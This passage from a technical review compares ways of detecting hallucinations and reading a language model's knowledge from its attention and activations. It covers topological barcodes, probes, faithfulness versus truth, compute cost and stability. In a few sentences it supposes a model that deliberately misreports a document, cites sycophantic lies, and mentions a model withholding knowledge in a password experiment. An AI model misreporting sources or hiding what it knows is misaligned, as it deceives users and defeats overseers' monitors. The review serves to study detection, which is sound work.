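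The advantage disappeared when Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) retested it in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They computed both measures for every head and trained the same kind of logistic regression on each, using four models and seven datasets. Averaged over the 28 combinations, the AUROC was 0.812 for both the divergence and the attention ratio. The forest therefore seems to help when labels are scarce and the method can use only a few heads, but not when a classifier can learn to combine all of them.

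A third measure, based on attention sinks, did slightly better than both. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. Binkowski and colleagues scored each token by the average attention it receives from later tokens, and gave a classifier the highest scores from every head. This method was best in 23 of the 28 combinations. They argue that the divergence partly depends on the same signal, since sinks have short edges to many tokens and are likely to appear in the forest.

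Their retest also suggests that the divergence measures more than support from a document. Several of the datasets, such as TriviaQA, supply a question but no passage, and the divergence still predicted wrong answers there, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 on TriviaQA. Attention therefore carries some information about correctness even without a text to copy from, although it may only reflect the model's uncertainty. *CodeTD* (2026) uses attention topology to predict whether generated code works, and it outperformed two versions of TOHA on that task.

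### Loops that last from layer to layer

TOHA looks at each head separately. *HalluZig* instead follows changes in attention through the whole model. At each layer it averages the attention weights over all heads and keeps the strongest 10% as edges. Zigzag persistence then follows loops from layer to layer, here through the combined edges of neighbouring graphs instead of the part they share:

G₁ ⊆ (G₁ ∪ G₂) ⊇ G₂ ⊆ (G₂ ∪ G₃) ⊇ G₃ …

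The method discards short-lived loops as noise. It then turns the barcode into an image, an entropy value or a count of loops at each stage. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) uses the result to predict whether the text is hallucinated. The hypothesis is that supported statements produce stable loops, while hallucinations produce many short-lived ones.

The headline results are the best of several runs. The table compares them with the image version's average over five runs and with the strongest attention-based baseline. FAVA contains Wikipedia-style passages with human labels. The other two datasets contain questions, with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

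| Dataset and model | Best run | Average of five runs | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| FAVA, Vicuna-7B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

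On average, the method beat the baselines on FAVA and TruthfulQA but not on NQ-Open. The TruthfulQA results are fragile because one set of labels has 711 answers in one class and only 91 in the other, so a 20% test set would contain about 18 answers from the smaller class. One baseline, which uses eigenvalues of the attention graph, scored 0.59 here on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.76 in Binkowski and colleagues' experiments. *HalluZig* attributes such differences to the unbalanced labels and sampling settings. Its experiments don't include a linear probe on activations.

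The number of loops also depends heavily on text length. A connected graph with E edges and T tokens has E − T + 1 independent loops. If a tenth of all token pairs become edges, a 100-token text has 495 edges and 396 loops, while a 200-token text has 1,990 edges and 1,791 loops. A classifier could therefore do well partly because hallucinated passages are longer or shorter than accurate ones, and *HalluZig* reports no control for this.

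Following loops across layers seemed to help. A version that computed a separate barcode for each layer had an F1 score about 13 points lower. A classifier trained on Vicuna's attention also worked on Llama-3-8B, and one trained on Llama-3-8B's attention worked on Vicuna. They beat the LLM-Check baseline by 3 and 7 points, respectively. But the FAVA labels belong to fixed passages that both models read, so the classifiers may have learned features of those texts.

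Another result supports the same conclusion. On a set of summaries, the method had an AUROC of 0.73 when it used attention from the model that wrote them, and 0.73 and 0.74 when it used attention from two other models that read them. The signal is useful for checking text, but it is poor evidence of knowledge that only the writing model has, because other models' attention supplies it too.

*HalluZig* also reports "early" detection, meaning early in the network's layers. The first 70% of layers gave over 98% of the F1 score obtained with all layers. The method still needs the complete text, so it can't stop a hallucination before the model has written it.

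### Which document, and which question?

Two related methods use barcodes of activations for narrower purposes. In *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026) tried to identify which entry in a computer log influenced a response about a cyberattack. They removed one entry at a time from the prompt, computed a barcode from the response tokens' activations at every layer, and added up how far the barcodes moved. In one example, removing the entry that recorded the attacker's tool moved them by a total of 1,951, while removing any other entry in the final comparison moved them by less than 800.

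The average accuracy was above 97%, but only 20 of the 587 entries were relevant, so a method that rejected every entry would be 96.6% accurate. The F1 scores, which are more informative, ranged from 0.15 to 0.71 and were lowest when the response shared almost no wording with the log. Fayyazi and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write the response and then kept it fixed. The experiment therefore measures how an entry changes a model's processing of a given response, regardless of whether the response is true. Since the response tokens are the same with and without the entry, one could also compare their activations directly, but the study doesn't test this simpler method.

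*TIPS*, the method for detecting ambiguous questions, computes its barcode before the model answers, so it would give the same score to a supported and an unsupported answer to the same question. It may still help prevent bad answers. Jiang and colleagues used the barcodes to find similar questions and built a steering direction from those questions' activations. On questions the models had originally handled badly, 51% of steered responses acknowledged the problem or declined to answer, compared with 27% for a method that steers a few selected neurons.

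### Supported by the text or believed by the model

An answer can be faithful to the supplied text without being true, and true without being faithful. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define a claim as faithful if the retrieved documents entail it and as factual if established knowledge supports it. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the possibilities are:

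| Supplied text | Answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Canberra as the capital | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Names Sydney as the capital | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Doesn't mention the capital | Canberra | No | Yes |
| Doesn't mention the capital | Sydney | No | No |

A perfect detector of unsupported answers would accept the answers in the first two rows and flag those in the last two. It would miss the false document in the second row and flag correct knowledge in the third. The second row is the dangerous one for ELK because the model may represent Canberra as the capital and still repeat what the document says, so its answer would look well grounded.

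Fadeeva and colleagues tested this kind of case with Llama 3B Instruct on four question-answering datasets. They had GPT-4o insert plausible errors, such as wrong dates or places, into half of the retrieved passages. They measured how well different scores identified true answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is perfect. A separate language model's estimate of whether the passages supported the answer scored −0.03, compared with 0.23 when the researchers instead replaced half the passages with irrelevant ones.

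A different score worked much better on the falsified passages. Fadeeva and colleagues removed the passages from the prompt and calculated how probable the model found the same answer without them. This reached 0.41, compared with 0.22 for irrelevant passages. It is a simple way to elicit what the model would say from memory, and it uses neither a probe nor topology. It wasn't the only useful signal, since semantic entropy scored 0.45. The best result, 0.48, came from combining estimates of faithfulness and truth:

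P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true, if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true, if unfaithful)

The experiment didn't include TOHA, but TOHA relies on copying heads, so there is reason to expect the same weakness. Copying "Sydney" from a false document requires the same kind of attention as copying "Canberra" from an accurate one. TOHA could even miss an answer that contradicts the supplied text. If a document says a drug had no effect and the answer says it had an effect, nearly every word in the answer appears in the prompt. A model that deliberately misreports a document might also attend closely to the passage it is misreporting.

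A direct test would take questions that a model answers correctly without documents, supply documents containing false answers, and compare the responses that repeat the error with those that don't. A topological score that detected the model's knowledge should flag the repeated errors, even though the documents support them. Neither Bazarova and colleagues nor *HalluZig* ran such a test.

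## What do these methods cost, and how stable are their readings?

A linear probe adds almost no computation to running a model, and small errors in an activation barely change the probe's score. Most of the alternatives need more computation. Many also depend on distances between activations, so they are sensitive to outliers, rescaling and irrelevant variation. Persistent homology has a stability theorem, which guarantees that small movements of the points change the barcode only by a small amount, but a barcode could still mean something different on a new task.

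### Multiplications, edges and triangles

A linear probe does 4,096 multiplications on an activation with 4,096 entries. An 8-billion-parameter model does roughly 8 billion for each token, so the probe adds about one part in two million to the model's computation. The table gives approximate counts for other methods.

| Method | Multiplications per reading | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 4,097 |
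| Attention pooling | 8,192 per token | 8,193 |
| Step lengths and turning angles over 32 layers | 260,000 | None |
| Multilayer probe, 256 hidden units | 1 million | 1 million |
| Local dimension, 2,000 reference activations | 8 million | 8 million |
| Quadratic probe | 17 million | 8 million |
| Kernel probe, 10,000 stored examples | 41 million | 41 million |
| All distances in a cloud of 4,096 activations | 34 billion | 17 million |

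Even the last row takes only about as much compute as the model uses to process four tokens. Most of the compute for a barcode goes into finding the loops, because a full Vietoris–Rips complex on n points has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles.

| Points | Edges | Triangles | Edges that end a cluster bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,128 | 341,376 | 127 |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 178 million | 1,023 |
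| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion | 4,095 |

At eight bytes each, 11.4 billion triangles would take up about 92 GB.

Computing cluster bars doesn't require the triangles, because a triangle can't connect points that its edges haven't already connected. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps each one that joins two separate clusters. Every edge it keeps ends one cluster bar, and together these edges form the minimum spanning tree. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (Zhang, Xiao and Wang, 2020) reports that this takes roughly n² steps and that no known algorithm is as fast for loops or cavities.

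Good software avoids much of the work for loops too. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes a program that recomputes triangles as needed instead of storing them. It also takes shortcuts for loops that appear and are filled by a triangle at the same distance, since their bars have no length. In a benchmark of 2,000 points, only 576 of about 1.4 million loops had bars of non-zero length, and the shortcuts cut the running time from 40.3 seconds to 2.4. On 4,096 points, with a distance cutoff and higher-dimensional holes included, Ripser took 43 seconds and 1.1 GB of memory, while another program, Gudhi, took 344 seconds and 17.8 GB. Zhang et al. later used a graphics processor to make Ripser up to 30 times faster.

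These times may be too low for activations. A distance cutoff saves computation by excluding long edges, but it excludes few edges if most distances are similar, as they often are in high-dimensional clouds. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) reports that the worst-case time to find loops grows as the sixth power of the number of points, so doubling the number of points could multiply the time by 64.

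Subsampling, which Fay and colleagues used, is the simplest way to reduce computation. Taking a quarter of the points leaves about one sixty-fourth of the triangles, but it also changes the barcode. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have a loop bar from 0.52 to 1.73, but with six points the bar starts at 1.00. Barcodes are therefore comparable only if they come from clouds with the same number of points.

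### Labels, reference activations and delay

Labelled examples are often harder to get than computing power. A mean-difference probe can work with a few dozen examples, and TOHA usually needs about 100, while the larger probes in *Telling FIBS* used many thousands. Researchers can compute a local dimension or a barcode without labels, but they still need some labels to choose a layer and a cutoff, or to learn whether a high value indicates truth or falsehood.

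Methods based on neighbours also need a stored set of reference activations. At two bytes per number, 2,000 activations take up only about 16 MB per layer. A bigger problem is that the reading depends on which texts the activations come from. Ruppik, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces*, computed a barcode for each token from a neighbourhood of 128 activations and used it to help find important terms in dialogues. They warn that the choice of reference texts may have a big impact, since the neighbours of "Prince" might concern the British royal family in news articles but a restaurant called Curry Prince in reviews.

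Yin and colleagues tested this dependence by estimating the local dimension of answers to one dataset from neighbours in another. This usually made detection of wrong answers only slightly worse, and sometimes improved it when the neighbours came from a dataset on which the model was more accurate.

In live use, a linear probe can score each token as soon as the model has computed the relevant layer. Attention pooling can update running totals with each token. Local dimension adds about 8 million multiplications per scored token, or a thousandth of the model's own computation. A barcode for a batch of prompts is available only after the whole batch has run, and *HalluZig* can run only once the text is complete.

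Attention graphs also require extra storage or computation. A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million attention weights per head, or 51 billion across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Fast attention software normally avoids storing these weights, so a monitor would have to save or recompute them. TOHA needs them for only a few heads and is faster than methods that sample extra answers.

### The stability theorem

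Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, state the theorem as

d_B(barcode of X, barcode of Y) ≤ 2·d_GH(X, Y)

where X and Y are two point clouds. The bottleneck distance d_B matches the bars of one barcode with those of the other and records the largest movement of any bar's end. A bar may remain unmatched at a cost of half its length. Of all possible matchings, d_B uses the one with the smallest maximum cost.

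The Gromov–Hausdorff distance d_GH compares the clouds themselves. A pairing matches every point in each cloud with at least one point in the other, and the best pairing makes the largest change in distance between points as small as possible. If that change is δ, then d_GH is δ/2. By the theorem, the ends of matched bars therefore move by at most δ, and only bars of length 2δ or less can appear or vanish. The bound is tight because some clouds reach it.

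If each corner of the unit square moves by at most 0.05, no distance can change by more than 0.1. The loop, which originally lasted from 1 to 1.41, must appear between 0.9 and 1.1 and vanish between 1.31 and 1.51. It can't disappear altogether, because its length of 0.41 is more than 2 × 0.1.

The theorem limits how far each bar can move but not how many short bars can appear. A tiny disturbance of a large cloud could create hundreds of very short loops, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the number of loops, one of Fay and colleagues' statistics, is stable. The limit on how far bars can move also becomes large if even one point moves a long way.

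### Outliers, scaling and the choice of distance

Adding a fifth point to the square, 10 units from the nearest corner, doesn't change the loop, but it adds a cluster bar from 0 to 10 to the barcode. The average death of the finite cluster bars rises from 1 to 3.25, and their entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.79. In a cloud made from one prompt's tokens, a single token with an unusually large activation could have this effect.

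A fifth point at the centre of the square does the opposite and removes the only loop. It connects to all four corners at 0.71. When the sides appear at 1, each forms a triangle with the centre, and the four triangles fill the square immediately.

*Robust Topological Inference in the Presence of Outliers* (Vishwanath, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2022) uses a median-of-means distance to reduce the influence of outliers. This method divides the data into blocks, measures the distance to each block and takes the median. Another method, described in *Topological Data Analysis* (2016), averages the squared distances to several nearest neighbours, so that an isolated point has less influence. Both methods add a setting for the researcher to choose, such as the number of blocks or neighbours.

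Rescaling changes a barcode even when no information is lost. For example, doubling only the horizontal coordinate turns the square into a rectangle, whose loop lasts from 2 to 2.24 instead of from 1 to 1.41. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would halve that coordinate's weight and make the same predictions. The mean-difference probe's predictions can change, because stretching a coordinate increases its influence on the score.

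Normalising every activation to length 1 can remove the difference that a barcode would otherwise detect. The circles of radius 1 and 3 from the earlier example become the same circle. Without normalisation, though, differences in length may dominate the barcode.

The loops these methods find also depend on the choice of distance. For activations of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. The nearest neighbours are the same under both, but a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.41 in Euclidean distance lasts from 0.5 to 1 in cosine distance. A larger change of distance can alter which loops stand out. *Intrinsic persistent homology via density-based metric learning* (2020) uses the Fermat distance, which favours paths made of many short steps between data points. If step lengths are squared, two steps of length 1 add up to 2, while one step of length 2 counts as 4. On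 a single closed curve shaped like a pair of glasses, there were two prominent loops with Euclidean distance but only one, the correct number, with the Fermat distance.

### Why distances become less informative

Real clouds vary in many ways unrelated to truth, such as topic and wording. Researchers often model this variation as independent noise in every entry. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d entries, two points that were originally a distance s apart are now typically

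√(s² + 2dσ²)

apart. On a circle of radius 1, s ranges from 0 to 2. With σ = 0.25 and d = 50, the new distances range from about 2.5 to 3.2, so points on opposite sides of the circle are hardly farther apart than neighbours.

Damrich and co-authors tested this case with 1,000 points. They scored each barcode by the difference in length between its two longest loop bars, divided by the length of the longest. In 50 dimensions, the score for Euclidean distance fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With the noise fixed at 0.25, the loop was undetectable above about 30 dimensions.

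They recovered the loop by joining each point to its nearest neighbours and basing the distance between two points instead on how easily a random walk could travel between them. One stray edge across the circle can greatly shorten the shortest path, but it has little effect on a distance that uses all the routes. These distances also did best on real gene-activity data with known cycles, though they offered no advantage on a sparsely sampled doughnut surface.

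*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a fixed number of points with independent noise in every entry. As the number of entries, d, grows, the error in the cluster bars grows in proportion to √d. Loops appear at ever larger distances, but the lengths of their bars stay bounded. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because small errors in many entries can add up to a large movement of the point.

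Reducing the number of dimensions first can help. Hiraoka and colleagues show that a normalised form of principal component analysis limits the damage, but Damrich and colleagues object that it requires knowing the true dimension. In *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022) prove that ordinary principal components approximately preserve the underlying distances if there are many points and each point has many more entries than there are points. When each point has 4,096 entries, that is 32 times the number of points in a cloud of 128, but only equal to the number in a cloud of 4,096. Principal components also keep the largest sources of variation, which may not include truth.

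High dimensionality, like noise, can make distances similar. In an example from *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions were mostly around 25, and none was below 20. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which points are nearest. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same tendency, in which the distance to the nearest neighbour approaches the distance to a typical point.

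For normally distributed data with d independent dimensions, the standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2d) of their average, which is 1.1% for 4,096 dimensions and 7% for 100. The 7% figure may be more realistic, since Ying and colleagues found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in their activations.

This problem affects a linear probe less. Suppose each of an activation's 4,096 entries changes by an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The activation typically moves by 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. If the probe's weight vector has length 1, its score changes by only about 0.01, because most of the movement is at right angles to that vector.

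### Errors in dimension and curvature

Estimates of local dimension depend on ratios of neighbour distances, so they have the same problem. In the earlier example, adding 9 to each distance raised the estimate from 1.3 to 5.9. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found this pattern in the early layers of language models, where the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. This moved the ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. A higher estimate in a later layer may therefore mean that the activations have spread out overall rather than that they contain more independent features.

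Using more neighbours has drawbacks, but it reduces random error. Under ideal conditions, the random error in an estimate for a single point is about 26% with 20 neighbours, 10% with 100 and 4.5% with 500. Yin and colleagues reported average dimensions of 9.4 for correct answers and 12.4 for wrong ones, a difference of about 32%. With 20 neighbours, the error on one answer would be almost as large as this difference. Lower random error may be partly why their predictions kept improving as they used more neighbours.

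*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) measured the percentage error of several estimators. TwoNN uses the distances to the two nearest neighbours, while MiND and Gride can use more.

| Sample size | Neighbours (MiND and Gride) | MiND | Gride | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 10 | 14.1% | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 11.9% |
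| 2,500 | 10 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| 2,500 | 20 | 8.1% | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 10.8% |

More samples improved every method, but with 2,500 samples, using more neighbours made MiND and Gride worse. In language models, *Less is More* (2025) found that the average local dimension stabilised as the text sample grew, and that smaller neighbourhoods gave more varied estimates.

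These errors are probably lower than those for activations. The test data in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), for example, have at most 96 entries per point. *Concentration bounds for intrinsic dimension estimation using Gaussian kernels* (2025) compared three estimators on 100 to 10,000 points at four noise levels, and none was best in every case.

More data may not solve the problem if noise and curvature occur together. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise–curvature dilemma. Without noise, curvature had little effect on the estimates, but as noise increased, the estimates deteriorated faster on strongly curved surfaces. For example, on a circle of radius 1 with noise of 0.1 in each of 50 entries, noise alone puts points about 1 unit apart. A smaller neighbourhood would mainly reflect the noise, but one extending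 1 unit along the circle in each direction would cover about a third of it and no longer be nearly flat.

Noise also makes straight paths look curved. If three points lie on a line, each 1 unit from the next, moving the middle one sideways by 0.1 makes the path turn by 11°. Noise of 0.1 in each of a point's 50 coordinates typically moves it by 0.71, and if only the middle point moves, the path turns by about 70°. Averaging over many angles doesn't remove the error, because a turning angle can't be negative.

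Curvature estimates for whole point clouds have different limits. In *Diffusion Curvature for Estimating Local Curvature in High Dimensional Data*, Bhaskar, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) measure how likely a random walk is to stay near its starting point. The walk tends to stay close where the surface curves like a sphere and to disperse where it curves like a saddle. They caution that the method requires accurate sampling and gives only relative, non-negative values. It can rank two regions by curvature, but a single region's value doesn't show whether it is flat.

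### Layers, wording and quantisation

Changing the layer can reverse a reading, as it did for city probes on negated statements and for several of the topological differences Fay and colleagues reported. The wording or format of the prompt also affected linear probes, multilayer probes and local dimension. No one appears to have run comparable tests on activation barcodes, keeping the answers the same while rewording the prompts.

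Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *TopoQuant* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared cluster bars before and after quantisation in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The bars, computed from the matrices that produce attention, hardly changed at five bits or more but changed sharply below four.

Rababah and colleagues also checked how often the original and quantised models gave the most attention to the same earlier token. The table shows the results on ARC, a set of science questions.

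| Model | 8 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Even at eight bits, the two quantised Llama models disagreed with their originals about a quarter of the time, although the bars had hardly changed. Something other than quantisation may have caused much of this disagreement, since it barely grew between eight and four bits. Either way, similar bars didn't guarantee similar attention. Topological features alone predicted a related measure of agreement poorly, with an R² of at most 0.41. Adding basic facts about the quantisation and the layer raised the R² to as much as 0.85, but using only those facts gave an R² of up to 0.75.

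For four- to eight-bit versions, the analysis took about a fifth as long as running the benchmark. However, it measured weights rather than activations and had no labels for truth, so it doesn't show how much quantisation changes a truth probe or a barcode of activations. It does suggest a risk, especially below four bits, for scores such as TOHA's, which depend on attention weights.

### Stable numbers and stable meanings

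Linear probes also have a simple stability guarantee, because moving an activation by at most r changes the score by at most r times the length of the weight vector. This guarantee does not ensure that the probe's direction will separate truth from falsehood on other kinds of statements. The probes that Ying and colleagues fitted on ordinary facts did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies.

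The stability theorem for barcodes also doesn't guarantee that a rule learned from one model will work on another. In Fay and colleagues' password experiment, withholding knowledge moved the loops to larger distances in Llama 3 8B but to smaller ones at the last layer of Mistral 7B. A rule learned from one model would therefore fail on the other, even if both barcodes were perfectly stable under small movements of the points.

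An unstable reading can also be useful. Although Yin and colleagues' dimension estimates varied between 6 and 30 and fell as they used more neighbours, wrong answers could still get higher estimates than correct ones. But a cutoff chosen with one sample size and number of neighbours might be useless with another. Repeated sampling can show how much a reading varies. To find out whether it still means the same thing, researchers have to fix the layer, reference activations, settings and cutoff, and then test the method on a labelled task they didn't use to choose them.
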